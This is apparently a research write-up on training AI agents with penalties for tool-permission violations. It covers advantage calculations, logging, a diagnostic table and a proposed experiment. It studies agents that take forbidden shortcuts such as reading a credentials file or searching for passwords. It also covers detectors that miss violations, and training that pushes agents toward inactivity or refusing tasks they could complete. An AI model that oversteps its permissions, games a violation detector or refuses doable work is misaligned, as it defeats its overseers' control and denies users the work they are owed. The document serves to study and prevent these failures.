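When Agarwal and colleagues had the judge rate each attempt separately instead of in pairs, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% on harmful requests and from 15% to 10% on benign ones. It also completed more ordinary tasks, 89% instead of 84%. They conclude that pairwise comparison is essential for safe behaviour. Pairwise comparison did better on safety, but some of that advantage may come from a greater tendency to refuse requests in general.

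### What to log

**Groups in which violations vary.** An episode-level penalty can teach the model something only when attempts in the same group differ in their violations. If each attempt at a prompt violates independently with probability v, the share of such groups is

$$1 - v^G - (1-v)^G,$$

counting at most one violation per attempt. With v at 12.5% on every prompt and groups of eight, the share is 66%. But if the model always violates on one prompt in eight and never on the others, the average rate is still 12.5% and the share is zero. The average violation rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

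If a monitor gives continuous scores, they differ slightly in nearly every group. Eight honest failures might score between 0.01 and 0.03, and dividing by σ would turn those small differences into full-strength advantages. The designer should therefore count groups by labelled violations, not by whether the monitor's scores vary.

The penalty's effective weight in each group is $p\sigma_C/\sigma_{total}$. Its distribution across groups is more informative than its average, since an average of 0.6 could mean that most groups are near 0.6 or that half are near 0.2 and half are at 1. Without division by σ, the ratio still shows how much of a group's variation in reward comes from violations, but it no longer sets the size of the update.

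The designer can test the effect of p without further training by saving the rewards of a few hundred groups and recomputing their advantages with p doubled. In the group of eight successes with two violations, GRPO gives the violating attempts an advantage of −1.73 at both values of p. If the same is true of most groups with violations, there is no point in tuning p.

A positive mean advantage for successful violating episodes suggests that training may be reinforcing the violation, although the violation can still become rarer if clean successes get higher advantages. The designer should compute this mean separately for groups with mixed results and groups in which every attempt succeeds. In the running example, the advantages are +0.77 in the mixed group and −1.73 in the all-success group. Their average of −0.48 looks reassuring but hides the positive advantage on tasks where the violation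 may have helped. With call-level penalties, the log should also separate the violating calls from the rest of their episodes.

The mean advantage of clean failures is also worth recording. If it is often positive, the penalty may be training the agent to give up.

Violations, success, tool use and refusals belong in separate logs because one measure can improve while another worsens. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gives an example from supervised training, in which a main agent decides what files and tools its helper agents may use. Training a 35-billion-parameter model on one existing dataset raised task completion from 45.0% to 46.5% but lowered the precision of its tool permissions, which measures how well it avoided granting unnecessary access, from 59.9% to 42.3%. Training on the paper's own data, built from written procedures that specify what each step needs, raised completion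 to 56.6% and precision to 73.3%.

*From Procedures to Permissions* points out that a record of what an agent accessed doesn't show what it needed. For the repair task, the designer therefore has to write down the permitted directory in advance instead of inferring it from successful attempts.

The violation log should include blocked attempts and violations in failed episodes. Tu and Tu's excess-authority rates count only successful episodes, so they could fall even if the agent oversteps just as often in failed ones. Refusals of tasks that can be done within scope are failures and should be counted separately from correct refusals of tasks that can't. Tracking tool calls per episode helps to reveal an agent that has become inactive, which Wang's early-warning rule wouldn't catch without changes.

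The detector that sets the penalty shouldn't be the only measure of whether the penalty works. In *hacktrace*, a separate judge labelled the passing attempts, and people can check a sample of episodes in the same way. That sample should include episodes the detector didn't flag.

### From symptoms to tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Violations persist, and few groups contain both violating and clean attempts | The model has too few comparisons to learn from | Sample more attempts on prompts where violations are occasional |
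| Violations persist, and violating successes have positive advantages in mixed groups | p is below the break-even point | Raise p above the failure rate of clean attempts |
| Changing p has no effect | Division by σ cancels it | Recompute saved groups with p doubled |
| Violations fall, then level off too high | The KL term preserves them, or violating still pays on some tasks | Lower β in one run, and list the remaining violations by task |
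| Violations, tool calls and success all fall | The reward favours inactivity, or false alarms make work costly | Check the advantages of clean failures, and run the detector on permitted calls |
| Useful calls that often accompany violations become rare | The whole episode takes the blame | Charge only the violating call |
| The detector reports fewer violations, but human labels don't | The detector misses some kinds of violation | Label a sample of unflagged episodes |
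| Violations fall on familiar tasks only | The training tasks are too narrow | Test a different interface, then add new kinds of task |
| Seeds differ widely | Too few violations to learn from, or unstable tool use | Compare malformed calls and informative groups by seed |

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so it helps to change one setting at a time. For example, two of Tu and Tu's seeds produced malformed arguments for some unfamiliar tools, which would lower safe success even if the penalty worked perfectly. As Tu and Tu suggest, supervised training on a few examples before reinforcement learning might fix this, but a larger p probably wouldn't.

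### An experiment to isolate placement

A fair comparison has to change which calls the penalty affects and leave everything else alone. Let $c_{i,t}$ be 1 if call t of attempt i violates and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar c_t$ be its mean over the group. The two placements are then

$$\text{end of episode:}\quad \hat A_{i,t} = \frac{(R_i - \mu_R) - p\,(C_i - \mu_C)}{D},$$

$$\text{per call:}\quad \hat A_{i,t} = \frac{(R_i - \mu_R) - p\,(c_{i,t} - \bar c_t)}{D}.$$

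D is $\sigma_{total}$ in runs with division and 1 in runs without it. Under both placements, $\sigma_{total}$ is computed from the episodes' total rewards. If every attempt that violates does so at call 12, the two formulas differ only for the other 39 calls.

Combining the two placements with the two values of D and two values of β gives eight versions. Zero and 0.04 are sensible choices for β. With β at zero, runs with and without division don't also differ in the balance between the reward and the KL term. Four more versions without a penalty, one for each combination of D and β, would show the effect of the task reward alone. With five seeds each, the experiment needs 60 runs.

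Tu and Tu's scores from three seeds have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. With that much variation, a comparison between two versions with five seeds each would have a standard error of 4.2 points, which is too large to detect a 5-point difference reliably. Averaging over all the settings gives 20 runs for each placement and reduces the standard error to about 2.1 points. This assumes that placement has a similar effect in every setting. The estimates are also rough because the standard deviation comes from only three seeds.

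The tasks should include a forbidden shortcut whose benefit the designer knows. For example, the credentials file could raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 on some repair tasks and from 0.2 to 0.8 on others. The penalty should exceed 0.6, the larger gain, so that it passes the break-even point on both kinds of task. The starting model should also take the shortcut often enough that many groups contain attempts with and without a violation.

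The held-out tasks need at least three parts: new versions of the training tasks, unfamiliar kinds of task with different tools, and tasks that the agent can't complete within scope. ToolPrivBench showed why unfamiliar tasks matter, since Tu and Tu's model looked almost perfect on their own tests. On the last group, the agent should stop and report the problem.

The main measures would be the rate of attempted violations and the share of task attempts that succeed cleanly, both plotted against the number of training episodes. Since call 12 gets the same advantage from either formula, the two placements should eventually reach similar violation rates. The per-call version should reach them in fewer episodes if noise from the other calls seriously slows learning, and it should interfere less with useful calls such as running the tests. Counting password searches separately would show whether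 they persist longer when preparation isn't penalized.

A run of this kind is practical for small models. Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in about three and a half hours on eight GPUs, with up to four turns per episode. At that rate, 60 runs would take about 210 hours, though episodes of 40 calls would take much longer. Leaving out the versions with β at 0.04 would halve the work, and the remaining runs would still test placement with and without division by σ.
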